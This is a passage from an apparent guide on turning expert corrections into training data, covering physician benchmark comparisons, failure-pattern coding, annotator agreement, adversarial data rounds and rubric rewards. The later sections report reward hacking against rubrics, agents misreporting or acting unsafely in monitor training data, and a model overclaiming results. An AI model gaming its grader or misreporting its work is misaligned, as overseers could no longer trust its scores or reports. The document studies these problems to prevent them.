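OpenAI also used HealthBench to test whether physicians could write better answers than its models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, while answers that physicians wrote alone scored lowest. By April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 models outscored the physicians. The health technology site DHInsights reports that the physicians' versions were no longer significantly better than the newer models' answers. GPT-4.1 did the scoring, so it may have favoured answers like its own, although it applied criteria that physicians had written.

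Later comparisons had similar results. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* covers HealthBench Professional, a harder test in which about a third of the cases come from doctors looking for the models' weaknesses. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparison in which a human panel reviewed 3,500 answers from several models and from a separate group of physicians who wrote without AI. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI doesn't report whether the panel knew which answers came from physicians.

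These results give a developer with a strong model less reason to have physicians write or rewrite ordinary answers in later rounds. The physicians' answers may be worse than the model's own, and training on them could do harm. Physicians would probably help more by looking for remaining failures and writing the criteria for a good answer. A physician may still improve an individual answer that the model got wrong, though an average score doesn't show this.

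Judging answers also becomes harder in later rounds. Bai and colleagues' reward model was worse at predicting people's choices between answers when those answers came from later models. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians mostly agreed on clearly good or bad answers and disagreed on borderline ones. If later rounds focus on borderline cases, a developer should expect more disagreement and plan for more reviewers per answer.

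OpenAI relies heavily on physicians to judge its work on health. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times in two years, an average of roughly 2,300 times each, across 30 areas. By June 2026, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 answers, and OpenAI was turning their feedback into rubrics. Physicians also tested the health feature with connected medical data before its wider US launch in July, according to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that separates the effect of this feedback from that of using stronger models.

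## How single corrections are grouped into failure patterns

A pharmacist's correction shows what is wrong with one answer. The developer has to work out which other answers are wrong in the same way, because the new training examples will be based on these groups. If the developer groups the 18 corrections about children under "wrong dose", the new examples may cover doses in general and hardly mention children. Grouping them under "ignores the patient's age" would lead to more useful examples.

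### Building the list

Developers group corrections with a method borrowed from social scientists, who use it to analyse interviews. In open coding, a reader gives each error a short label, called a code, without choosing from a fixed list. In axial coding, the reader groups the codes, merges those that mean the same thing, splits those that cover two things, and defines the ones that remain.

Parikh (2026) documents every step in *Conduct Under Pressure*, a study of what language models do when a user insists on something false, asks for a document the model shouldn't write, or wants encouragement for a bad plan. Parikh read 40 conversations, wrote down 97 codes and grouped them into a draft list. Six language models then applied the draft to every conversation. Differences between their labels and Parikh's showed which definitions could be read two ways. Parikh removed one code, split another,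 tightened the weakest definition and renamed several codes. The final list has 17 codes for how a model holds its position or gives in, such as "held and warned".

Parikh then froze the list so that every result refers to the same definitions. A developer who compares rounds also needs fixed definitions, because if the definition of a pattern changes between rounds, its count may fall even though the model has not improved.

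It is harder to know when the list is complete. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of 705 user-reported problems with open-source language models, two annotators independently coded 20% of the reports and grouped the codes together. They then tried the list on unseen reports until they reached saturation, when new cases stop producing new codes. The pharmacists have only 45 corrections, so they may never reach saturation.

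The length of the list also depends on how much detail the developer wants. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that one remedy typically covers several categories of a published taxonomy. Giving an adult dose to a toddler or to a ten-year-old can therefore be one category if the same training examples would fix both errors. Short lists are also easier to apply. According to *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), coders generally agree well with only a few categories, results vary widely with 10 to 30, and even trained people struggle with complex lists.

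### Checking that two people apply it alike

Suppose two pharmacists separately decide which of the 45 corrections belong to the child-dose pattern. One picks 18 and the other picks 20, with 15 in common. They also agree on 22 that don't belong, so they agree on 37 of 45, or 82%. But two people picking at random in those proportions would agree 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

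κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.82 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.64

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The values 1 and 0 mean the same for Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of coders.

When Parikh and two student assistants separately coded 50 new conversations, their agreement (alpha) was only 0.46. It rose to 0.79 after Parikh ruled on the disagreements, but the paper acknowledges that the higher figure largely measures how consistent one person's rulings were. A developer should therefore calculate agreement before the coders discuss their labels.

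Agreement also varies by code. Between the language models and Parikh's final labels, kappa was 0.87 for "held and warned" but 0.21 for "held and explained". If coders can't agree on which answers belong to a pattern, they can't count it reliably, so the developer won't know whether the next round reduced it. None of Parikh's coders was a domain expert. Parikh considers that appropriate for conduct that non-specialists can judge, but recommends experts for clinical, legal and financial material.

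### Ruling out coincidence

A pattern that coders agree on may still be a coincidence. Suppose a developer checks 20 properties of the questions, such as length or topic, and none of them is related to the errors. If each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) offers a procedure for this problem called JANUS. It compares the model's error rate on questions with and without each property, then randomly reshuffles which questions are labeled as having the property to see how large a difference can arise by chance. To count as real, a difference must stand out from those produced by shuffling, then reappear in the same direction and at ten percentage points or more in questions the researchers set aside at the start.

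In a test with 160 questions about linked tables, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 65% of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. Five of the six patterns JANUS confirmed involved long chains, so those five were probably the same weakness. On two public benchmarks, with 150 and 115 questions, JANUS confirmed none of the 48 properties tested.

The errors on those benchmarks may still have followed patterns. In simulations with samples of these sizes, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. It confirmed a difference about 80% of the time only when the difference was at least 36 points, or 46 with the smallest sample. A developer with a few hundred reviewed answers can therefore confirm only very strong patterns. To check for a weaker one, the developer can write more questions of the suspected kind and see how often the model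 fails.

### Choosing what to fix first

Two measures from Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, help separate useful patterns from vague ones. The researchers designed them for deciding which weaknesses to teach a model's users, but a developer faces a similar choice.

coverage = faulty answers in the group / all faulty answers

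error ratio = faulty answers in the group / correct answers in the group

The child-dose pattern covers 18 of the 45 faulty answers, or 40%. In the held-out test set, the old model got 20 of 50 questions about children wrong, so its ratio of wrong to right answers (the error ratio) is 20/30, or 0.67. The heading "questions about medicines" would cover all 45 faulty answers, but its error ratio would be only 45/255, or 0.18, and it wouldn't show the developer what to change. Calculating the error ratio also requires counting the right answers, which the corrections don't include.

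Large failure patterns may become rarer as models improve. Stringham and colleagues found five groups of school mathematics problems on which GPT-3.5 Turbo had an error ratio of at least 0.5. These groups covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one such group, which covered 11.2% of its errors.

Neither measure reflects how much harm an error does. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, found 19 errors in AI-assisted summaries. In 12 of them, the summary used information in the wrong context, typically by presenting an old assessment as current. Another 6 were fabrications, such as illnesses the patient didn't have. Each group contained five major errors, which made up 42% of the context errors and 83% of the fabrications.

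Suppose that in a later round the pharmacists review 1,000 answers and count the errors of each kind. They also score how harmful each kind is relative to an unnecessary question, which counts as 1. The developer then estimates what share of those errors a fix would remove. Multiplying the count, the harm score and the share gives a priority score.

| Failure pattern | Cases per 1,000 | Harm per case | Share a fix would remove | Priority |
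|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks a second product with the same active ingredient | 22 | 10 | 60% | 132 |
| Doesn't say when to see a doctor | 30 | 5 | 50% | 75 |
| Recommends an unsuitable painkiller to someone on blood thinners | 4 | 30 | 50% | 60 |
| Asks for an age the user has already given | 60 | 1 | 90% | 54 |

The most frequent pattern ranks last, but the order is less certain than it looks in the table. With only four cases, the true rate of the blood-thinner error could be from about 1 to 10 per 1,000. If the pharmacists scored its harm at 100 instead of 30, its priority would rise to 200 and it would rank first. The developer should try several plausible scores and look for more cases when they could change the order.

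Patterns can also overlap. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) tested models on 100 research tasks and found that Claude Sonnet 5 overclaimed in 77 and had implementation discrepancies in 74. At least 51 tasks therefore had both problems, so fixing only one problem would leave many tasks faulty.

### Tools that help to find patterns

A functional test suite consists of short cases grouped by the behaviour they test. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) used one such suite, HateCheck, to test programs that detect hate speech. HateCheck has 3,728 messages in 29 tests, of which 18 cover different expressions of hate and 11 cover harmless messages that resemble them. A developer can see immediately from a failed test which pattern is involved, but a suite can only reveal weaknesses that its makers thought of. HateCheck's makers drew on earlier research and interviews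 with 21 workers at non-governmental organisations.

Automatic clustering can suggest failure patterns that nobody listed in advance. A program converts each error into a list of numbers, so that similar errors lie close together, and then looks for dense groups. *ProbeLLM* (2026) also compares failures at the edge of a group with similar questions the model answered correctly, which helps show where the weakness ends.

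*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic groupings of errors with groupings made by people, using a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. On real errors, four classic clustering methods scored between 0.01 and 0.05, and three language models scored between 0.07 and 0.17. On artificial errors with clear-cut types, GPT-4o scored 0.73 with the paper's method. The scores on real errors may be low partly because there is more than one sensible way to group them.

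The models also had to explain each error before grouping it. The strongest model gave the same explanation as a person in about two thirds of 297 cases, but GPT-4o's rate ranged from 19% to 94% depending on the dataset. When one answer was cut off by the length limit, GPT-4o described it only as incomplete and misaligned. A developer who relied on that description might write training examples of fuller answers instead of raising the limit.

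Asking a language model to find patterns in failures can work better than clustering them. Stringham and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the questions a model had failed and asked what they had in common. Another model then scored, from 1 to 5, how well the descriptions matched patterns the researchers already knew. The average scores ranged from 2.9 to 4.5, compared with 2.4 to 3.1 for an earlier method that used clustering.

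*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) built a larger taxonomy automatically, using a language model to sort about 7,000 failures by 83 models into 17 types. A second model chose the assigned type over a random one 92% of the time, but this is an easy test because most random types are plainly wrong. On three benchmarks known for demanding reasoning, about 44% of errors were mainly technical, such as miscalculations or missing parts of the answer. A developer who attributed low scores on these benchmarks to poor reasoning would have trained for the wrong problem for almost half the errors.

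Language models have become much better at proposing codes. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) cites a study of GPT-4 in which only 31% of its codes matched people's codes and 42% were unreasonable. In Parikh's study, a language model that wasn't told the purpose of the research proposed 15 of the 17 categories. Another model, given a one-sentence description, found all 17 but proposed 34 in total, including several that later failed the reliability check. Three other models predicted which of the 17 codes people would apply consistently, but their ranking correlated only weakly with the actual agreement, at 0.28. With so few codes, that correlation could easily be due to chance.

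Models are more dependable at applying a finished list. In one comparison in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original human coders about as well as those coders agreed with each other (about 0.44 versus 0.45). Clear definitions help a lot. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (Matveyenko, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.71 between models and people for well-specified codes but 0.23 for codes that required judging sentiment or intent, though the two figures come from different stages of testing.

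A developer could use a model to propose failure patterns and count them across thousands of answers. Experts would still need to decide which patterns are real, write the definitions and label a small sample as a check.

### Four rounds with four targets

Vidgen and colleagues provide the clearest public example of a project that changed its target from round to round. They started by training a classifier to label messages as hateful or not, using about 469,000 entries from 11 existing datasets. Over four rounds between September 2020 and January 2021, 20 trained annotators wrote about 10,000 messages per round. After each round, the researchers retrained the classifier on the new messages and the earlier data.

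In round 1, the annotators could try anything that might fool the classifier. For round 2, the researchers gave them 10 ways to disguise hate and 12 kinds of harmless message that classifiers tend to flag. The disguises included misspellings, rhetorical questions and hate phrased in positive words, and the harmless messages included profanity and insults aimed at objects. In round 3, the annotators looked for real hateful content online and wrote altered versions of it. In round 4, each annotator concentrated on one group, such as Muslims or women, and looked for harmless discussions of that group as well as hateful content. From round 2 onwards, half of the messages came from contrast sets.

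The last column of the table shows how each round's classifier, before retraining, scored on the same set of round 4 test messages. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless messages.

| Round | Target | Messages that fooled the classifier | F1 on round 4 test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free attack | 54.7% | 60.9 |
| 2 | Listed weaknesses | 34.3% | 60.9 |
| 3 | Real-world material | 27.8% | 74.8 |
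| 4 | Real-world material about an assigned group | 27.7% | 76.0 |

Training on the free attacks from round 1 did not change the score in the last column. Adding the round 2 data raised it by 14 points, and adding the round 3 data raised it by about one more. But a classifier trained only on round 3 data scored 73.2, close to the 74.9 for one trained only on round 2 data. The real-world material in round 3 was therefore a good target too, and it added little probably because the classifier had already learned much of the same thing from round 2. Round 2 introduced both the list and the contrast sets, so these results can't separate their effects.

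The error rates by type show what had improved. The annotators didn't record types in round 1.

| Type of hate | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for hateful people, groups or acts | 53.8% | 59.6% | 49.2% | 55.4% |
| Animosity (implicit or subtle abuse) | 40.1% | 53.8% | 44.5% | 46.4% |
| Derogation (explicit insults or attacks) | 28.7% | 29.2% | 26.9% | 28.3% |
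| Dehumanisation | 25.5% | 27.9% | 21.1% | 24.8% |
| Threats | 18.4% | 17.7% | 18.3% | 18.2% |

Between rounds 2 and 3, the error rate rose for every type of hateful message except threats, but the overall error rate fell, so the improvement must have come from harmless messages. From the round 2 classifier to the round 4 classifier, accuracy on HateCheck also rose more for harmless messages (67% to 93%) than for hateful ones (91% to 95%).

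Support for hateful people, groups or acts had the highest error rate, but it was not the obvious type to fix first because it made up only 207 entries, compared with 9,907 for derogation. However, the annotators chose what to write, so these numbers may not match what people post online.

Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. Vidgen and colleagues warn that the list for round 2 targeted weaknesses similar to those in HateCheck, so the suite may not be a fully independent test. They found no exact copies of HateCheck messages in the dataset, but 21 messages (0.05% of the dataset) matched once they ignored capital letters and punctuation. Even without copied messages, training on the same kinds of weakness could raise the score.

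Setting targets also caused problems. Some annotators in round 2 reused template sentences and changed only the name of the group, partly to cover many groups and partly to raise their success rate against the classifier. The researchers banned these templates because large numbers of near-identical sentences are easy for a classifier to learn. Other annotators wrote unrealistic messages to fit the weakness they had to exploit, so the researchers emphasized realism more in the instructions.

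The third problem appeared only in testing. The classifier scored well when the same annotators had written both the training and the test messages, but its score dropped substantially when the researchers held out some annotators' work, because it had partly learned how particular people write. The researchers then drew about half of each test set from annotators whose messages were not in the training data. A developer with four pharmacists could do the same by using one pharmacist's questions only for testing.

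As the targets became more realistic, agreement on original messages fell from an alpha of 0.82 in round 2 to 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4. Over the same rounds, animosity grew from 15% to 29% of the hateful messages, and people tend to disagree more about subtle abuse.

### From clinicians' ratings to four fixes

*Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) started from a rating scale. Behavioural activation is a treatment in which people with depression plan activities that may improve their mood. The researchers wrote a prompt that made GPT-4o lead a behavioural activation session in seven phases, and had other copies of GPT-4o play 48 patients. In 2024, ten psychotherapists and advanced trainees rated the sessions on 14 components, from 0 to 6, and commented on what the chatbot could do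 better.

The average score was 4.03, and 13 components scored above 3, the scale's threshold for satisfactory delivery. The lowest scores were 2.92 for explaining positive reinforcement (how rewards help people keep up an activity) and 3.02 for encouraging patients to track how activities affect their mood. The researchers used the scores and comments to identify four patterns and matched each with a change to the prompt.

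| Problem | Proposed fix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations of positive reinforcement vary widely | Break the task into small steps | Define it with an analogy, give examples, then check that the user understands |
| Instructions for tracking mood are vague | Supply a fixed template | Note the activity, the time, and mood before and after |
| The chatbot accepts unsuitable activities or rewards | Add clinical decision rules | If the user chooses food as a reward, also look for a non-food option |
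| The session turns into questions and answers | Add instructions for returning to the plan | Briefly acknowledge the question, then continue with the current step |

Some of these problems would not have been clear from the scores alone. Planning activities received the second-highest score, 4.98, yet the experts complained that the chatbot didn't check whether activities were suitable. In one session, it accepted an evening nap. The problem of sessions turning into questions and answers came from only two of the 48 sessions, but both had consistently low scores.

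Only one clinician rated each session. When another therapist rated 18 of the sessions, agreement on the average scores was moderate, at 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers haven't tested the four fixes, but suggest rerunning the same simulated sessions after each change to see whether it helps or causes new problems.

The simulated patients also limited which faults the clinicians could find. The clinicians rated them as too easy, at 1.23 out of 6 for difficulty, and criticised them for accepting the chatbot's suggestions too readily. Some of the patient descriptions included suicidal thoughts, but none of the simulated patients mentioned them explicitly during a session. The chatbot's crisis instructions were therefore never used, and the clinicians had no chance to find faults in them.

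## How a failure pattern becomes training examples

Before a model can train on a failure pattern such as "reassures people without asking about warning signs", the developer has to turn the pattern into examples. A single expert correction can become several kinds of example.

Suppose in a later round the pharmacists from the invented case read a question from someone who has had a terrible headache since lunchtime and wants to know whether ibuprofen will help. The model answers that headaches are common and usually harmless, gives the adult dose and recommends a glass of water. That is good advice for most headaches, but the model didn't ask whether this one started within seconds, followed a blow to the head or came with a stiff neck, fever, confusion or weakness, any of which could mean an emergency. The pharmacists find the same fault in answers about back pain, stomach pain and rashes.

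The table lists five kinds of training material that can come from the correction of the headache answer.

| Form | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | A complete new answer that asks about the warning signs, tells the user to get urgent help if any apply, and gives the dose if none do |
| Preference pair | The model's own answer with the reassurance cut and the questions added, marked as better than the original |
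| Written critique | A note such as "You reassured the user before checking for warning signs", which a model then uses to rewrite the answer |
| Rubric item | "Asks about warning signs before reassuring the user: 5 points" |
| Contrast case | A similar question in which the user has already ruled out the warning signs, with an answer that gives the dose straight away |

### Writing an answer or editing one

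A demonstration gives the most detailed signal, because supervised fine-tuning makes every word of the answer more likely. The model can learn which warning signs matter for a headache and how to ask about them without causing alarm. But a full answer takes a pharmacist longer to write than the other forms, and the model also copies its accidental features. When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, it noticed that even skilled annotators' writing varied widely, and that the model learned from their weak answers as well as their good ones.

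Editing is usually quicker and keeps most of the model's own wording. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta collected edits for its next generation of models. Annotators compared answers from two different models and rated how strongly they preferred one on a four-level scale. For some prompts, they then improved the better answer by editing it themselves or telling the model what to fix. These prompts then had three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

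The third answer is useful when both originals are faulty. Suppose one answer about the headache only reassures the user, and the other also mentions seeing a doctor if the pain lasts. Without an edit, the pharmacist can only mark the second as better, and training would push the model towards an answer that still contains no questions. Meta doesn't report a comparison of training with and without the edits, so the effect of the edits alone is unknown.

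The signal in a preference pair comes from the difference between its two answers. This is easiest to see in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Meta used in every round. If y⁺ is the better answer to a prompt x and y⁻ the worse one, training minimises

−log σ( β · [ log( π_new(y⁺ | x) / π_start(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π_new(y⁻ | x) / π_start(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

Here σ(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Meta set β to 0.1. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If the edited answer and the original open with the same two sentences, those sentences add the same amount to both logarithms and cancel. Training therefore acts on the text from the pharmacist's first change onwards.

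The formula depends only on the gap between the two answers. Suppose training makes the edited answer twice as likely as before and the original half as likely. The difference between the logarithms is log 4, or about 1.39. It is also log 4 if the edited answer becomes half as likely and the original an eighth as likely. The formula scores both outcomes equally, although in the second the model has become less likely to give the answer the pharmacist wanted. Meta added a training term that directly raises the probability of the better answer, partly to prevent this.

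Preference pairs also fail when the better answers share a feature unrelated to the fault. Adding questions about warning signs makes an answer longer, so the model could learn to write longer answers about everything. The pharmacists can reduce this risk by cutting unnecessary text as they edit and by including some pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

### When the experts' examples are unreliable

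A rushed or poorly chosen expert may write bad demonstrations and choose the wrong answer in a comparison. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) tested what training can still achieve with such unreliable feedback. In most of their experiments, a small language model served as the unreliable annotator for a larger one. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

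Supervised fine-tuning still worked to some extent, and the larger model became more accurate than the small model whose answers it had copied. Several rounds of DPO on the small model's comparisons then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the larger model worse. DPO did help when it used perfectly reliable comparisons instead.

Ye and colleagues trace the failure to β. When comparisons are unreliable, β has to be large to stop the model from overoptimising against the annotator's mistakes. But a large β also keeps the model close to its starting point, which is a problem if the model has copied many errors and needs to change a lot.

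Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same comparisons to repair the demonstrations. The developer splits the demonstrations into two halves and trains a model on each. Each model then writes new answers to the prompts in the half it hasn't seen, so it can't repeat memorised answers. An annotator compares each new answer with the existing demonstration, and the developer keeps the better one. The researchers replaced at most 15% of the demonstrations per round, then retrained the original model from scratch on the repaired collection.

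This beat DPO in all four experiments with simulated annotators and in a smaller one with people. The participants had one to two minutes to write each demonstration and up to a minute for each comparison. One of them explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as a natural forest missing from maps. In the comparison, a participant replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Replacing demonstrations without such comparisons made the models worse. Participants chose fewer of the model's answers in the second round, so the benefit may shrink over time.

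So if the pharmacists wrote their demonstrations in a hurry, the developer should have them compare those demonstrations with the model's answers before it collects more preference pairs. The developer has less reason to do this if the experts worked carefully. The study only partly applies to expert review, because people short of time make different mistakes from people who lack knowledge, and because the researchers didn't test training with a separate reward model.

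### Critiques that a model turns into revisions

An expert may be able to explain a fault faster than repair it. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether explanations are enough to train on, using a 6.1-billion-parameter model and 974 beginner-level programming tasks. The model attempted each task 30 times and failed every attempt on 321 tasks. For each of these 321, a worker chose one faulty program, explained in writing what was wrong and how to fix it, and then repaired the program.

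The researchers trained one copy of the model on 44 of these cases to repair a faulty program using a critique. They gave this copy the critiques for another 128 tasks, and it produced at least one working repair for 78 of them. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the 78 repairs. This final model received only the task, with no critique, and the researchers tested it on 100 other tasks.

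| Training data | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Reference programs supplied with the tasks | 22% | 63% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% | 68% |
| Repairs written by a model from human critiques | 36% | 68% |
| Critiques and repairs both written by OpenAI's InstructGPT | 25% | 59% |

The paper highlights a rise from 22% to 36%, but the 22% comes from a model that had become slightly worse after training on reference programs. The gain over the untrained model is 10 points. The reference programs were correct, but Chen and colleagues suspect they were too unlike the model's own code for it to learn much from so few. This supports editing a model's answers instead of writing new ones. The three-point lead over human repairs is too small to mean much on 100 tasks, and the two methods tied when the model had ten attempts.

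The workers earned $23 for critiquing and repairing each program, which took 27 minutes on average. At that price, the 172 critiques used for the final model cost just under $4,000. InstructGPT's critiques were much less useful than people's, but it is an old model, and the researchers expected the gap to narrow as models improved.

Critiques work less well when they cover several faults at once. The more bugs a critique described, the less often the model produced a working repair. The pharmacist should therefore write one note about the missing questions and a separate note about the dose if it is also wrong.

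Health answers also have no equivalent of the automatic tests that removed faulty repairs. In a second experiment, on summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers asked a language model whether each revision had followed the feedback, and they kept the best one. This check would catch a revised headache answer that still asked no questions, but it might miss one that asked the right questions and then gave the wrong dose. A pharmacist should therefore read the revisions before the developer trains on them.

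### Rubric items for an automatic grader

A rubric item lets an AI grader score whatever the model writes, though it doesn't show the model a good answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used rubric scores directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) did this with OpenAI's HealthBench, training on 4,000 of its conversations and keeping the other 1,000 for evaluation.

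Suppose the rubric for the headache question gives 5 points for asking about warning signs before reassuring the user, 4 for saying when to get urgent help and 3 for a correct dose. The model's original answer scores 3 out of 12, and the pharmacist's edited version scores 12. But an answer that asks about 25 warning signs, most of them irrelevant to headaches, also scores 12.

*RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence that models do exploit such gaps, learning to satisfy the letter of a rubric while the overall quality of their answers falls. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied this problem in a model trained on medical questions, using rubrics in which about 90% of the criteria rewarded including something in the answer and under 9% rewarded leaving something out. The problem was less severe with HealthBench's criteria, 22.5% of which rewarded leaving something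 out. The pharmacists should therefore include items such as "Doesn't ask for information that the user has already given".

As a remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains against exactly the same rubric for long. *RubricArmor* repairs faults in the rubric before training starts, and a developer could use both methods.

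A rubric item is also useless if the model never does what the item rewards. Many reinforcement learning methods sample several answers to a prompt and reinforce those that score above the average. If none of the answers asks about warning signs, they all lose the same 5 points, so the item doesn't affect which answers are reinforced. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *StepSafe* while training a safety monitor for AI agents. Before reinforcement learning, all eight of the monitor's sampled decisions were wrong at 5% of the steps they examined. A developer can avoid this problem by first training the model on a few demonstrations, so that at least some of the sampled answers ask about warning signs.

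### Contrast cases

Without contrast cases, the model could learn to ask about warning signs every time. To make one for the headache question, the pharmacist could add a sentence in which the user says the pain came on slowly, they haven't hit their head, and they have no fever, stiff neck, confusion or weakness. The right answer to this version gives the dose without further questions.

Asking can also be wrong when the situation is too urgent. If the user writes that the pain struck in a second and their neck is stiff, the model should tell them to get emergency help immediately. A good set of contrast cases therefore includes some messages the model should answer directly, some that need urgent action, and some where it should ask a question first.

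A contrast case shows the model which detail should change its behaviour. It takes little time to write once the original exists, but the pharmacist has to be sure that the change alters which answer is right. It fails when something else changes too. For example, users who rule out every warning sign write longer messages, so the model could learn to ask only when a message is short. To prevent this, the pharmacist can write some long messages that don't mention the one warning sign that matters.

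Gu and colleagues used contrast cases on a larger scale. Their monitor checks each action an AI agent proposes, such as sending a file, and either allows it, asks for clarification or stops it. They added 512 invented records of unsafe behaviour to the training data: 328 targeted mistakes the monitor was making, and 184 added examples to categories of the taxonomy that had too few.

Each of the 512 has a harmless counterpart with the same goal and the same history up to the decisive action. At that point one element differs, such as who receives the file or whether the agent has permission to send it. The monitor can't use the topic or the earlier steps to tell the two apart, so it has to judge the action itself.

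The added records changed the mix of failures in the monitor's training data. Among unsafe records, the share in which an agent misreported something important grew 7.9 times, and the share in which it handled an incident unsafely grew 3.2 times. Gu and colleagues report that adding the pairs to the training data let the monitor catch more violations and block less harmless work. But GPT-5.6 wrote the records, generated the twins and reviewed them, so any mistake it makes consistently could have passed all three stages. In the health case, a pharmacist should decide whether each twin's answer is right.

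### From a few corrections to a training set

The pharmacists may have only 30 corrections for the pattern, nearly all about the same few symptoms. To add variety, they can list what should differ between examples. Combining 12 symptoms, 5 kinds of user (such as a parent asking about a child) and 4 levels of detail in the question gives 240 combinations. A model can draft several questions for each, and the pharmacists can delete combinations that make no medical sense.

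Models can also draft the answers if they have clear instructions. For Llama 2, Meta wrote answer templates for different categories of risk. The instructions for misinformation were to refute the false claim, add context and point to other sources. Meta then used context distillation to train the model to answer risky prompts this way without the template. The template sometimes turned a good answer into a vague one, so Meta kept the new answer only if its safety reward model scored it above the original. A template for the headache pattern could instruct the model to ask about the relevant warning signs, explain what to do if any apply, and then answer the question for everyone else.

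*Interdisciplinary Development and Fine-Tuning of CARDIO, a Large Language Model* (Rullo, Maatouk and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division of work for a model that teaches people with HIV about heart health. Clinicians wrote safety guidelines and sample questions and answers, GPT-4 generated the conversations for fine-tuning, and expert evaluations guided the revisions. The model's scores improved, but the team changed both the prompt and the training, and patients had not yet tested the model.

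Synthetic examples need checking even when a strong model writes them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that training the largest model on code it had generated didn't help and could make it worse. Meta then ran the generated programs through automatic tests, let the model correct the ones that failed, and kept only the programs that passed. In all, Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic examples for coding.

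However, strict checks can remove useful examples. For some of its other coding data, Meta kept only answers that earlier versions of Llama 3 gave full marks for correctness and style. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because this removed too many of the hardest prompts, so Meta revised the answers to those prompts until they passed. The same could easily happen with health questions, since an AI grader is more likely to approve an answer about a simple headache than one about a confusing mixture of symptoms. The developer should compare the examples the filter removes with those it keeps.

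The pharmacists can't read every example, but they can use a sample to estimate an upper limit on the error rate. If they check 100 random examples out of 2,000 and find no faults, the true share of faulty examples could still be about 3%, or 60 examples. They should also check some examples for every symptom, because a model may get all the rash examples wrong and the rest right.

The developer then mixes the new examples into a much larger collection of general data, where 200 examples among 100,000 make up only 0.2%. Repeating each one five times raises their share to about 1%, but it adds no new situations and makes any shared phrase more prominent. If all the examples open with "Before I answer", the model may start to open its answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about recipes, the same way. Meta found that its early data contained too many apologies, so it identified phrases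 such as "I'm sorry" and limited how often they appeared.

There is no standard share of the training data for new examples. When Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 only on short texts, the model lost much of its ability to handle long ones. Mixing in 0.1% synthetic long examples gave the best results across short and long texts. But the model had already learned to handle long texts before fine-tuning, and a habit it has never had may need a larger share. Meta tested the results and adjusted its mix in every round, and a developer can likewise test two or three shares of the headache examples.

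### Sending experts the hard cases

Even with synthetic examples, the developer needs experts to label many preference pairs. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), short for "reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback", describes a way to label most of them automatically and reserve people's time for those an AI judge probably got wrong.

GPT-4o first labelled every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. For each pair, they subtracted the reward model's score for the answer GPT-4o rejected from its score for the answer GPT-4o preferred. A large positive difference means the label fits what the reward model learned from the rest of the data. A difference near or below zero suggests a hard case or a mistake. The researchers reversed the labels with the most negative differences and sent the next most doubtful pairs to people. They then trained a new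 reward model on the human labels and the most reliable AI labels, and repeated the process.

With human labels for 6% of a collection of assistant conversations, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on test pairs, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. On summaries of Reddit posts, human labels for 7% raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers also trained language models on the resulting labels. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each model's answers to those of the model before preference training.

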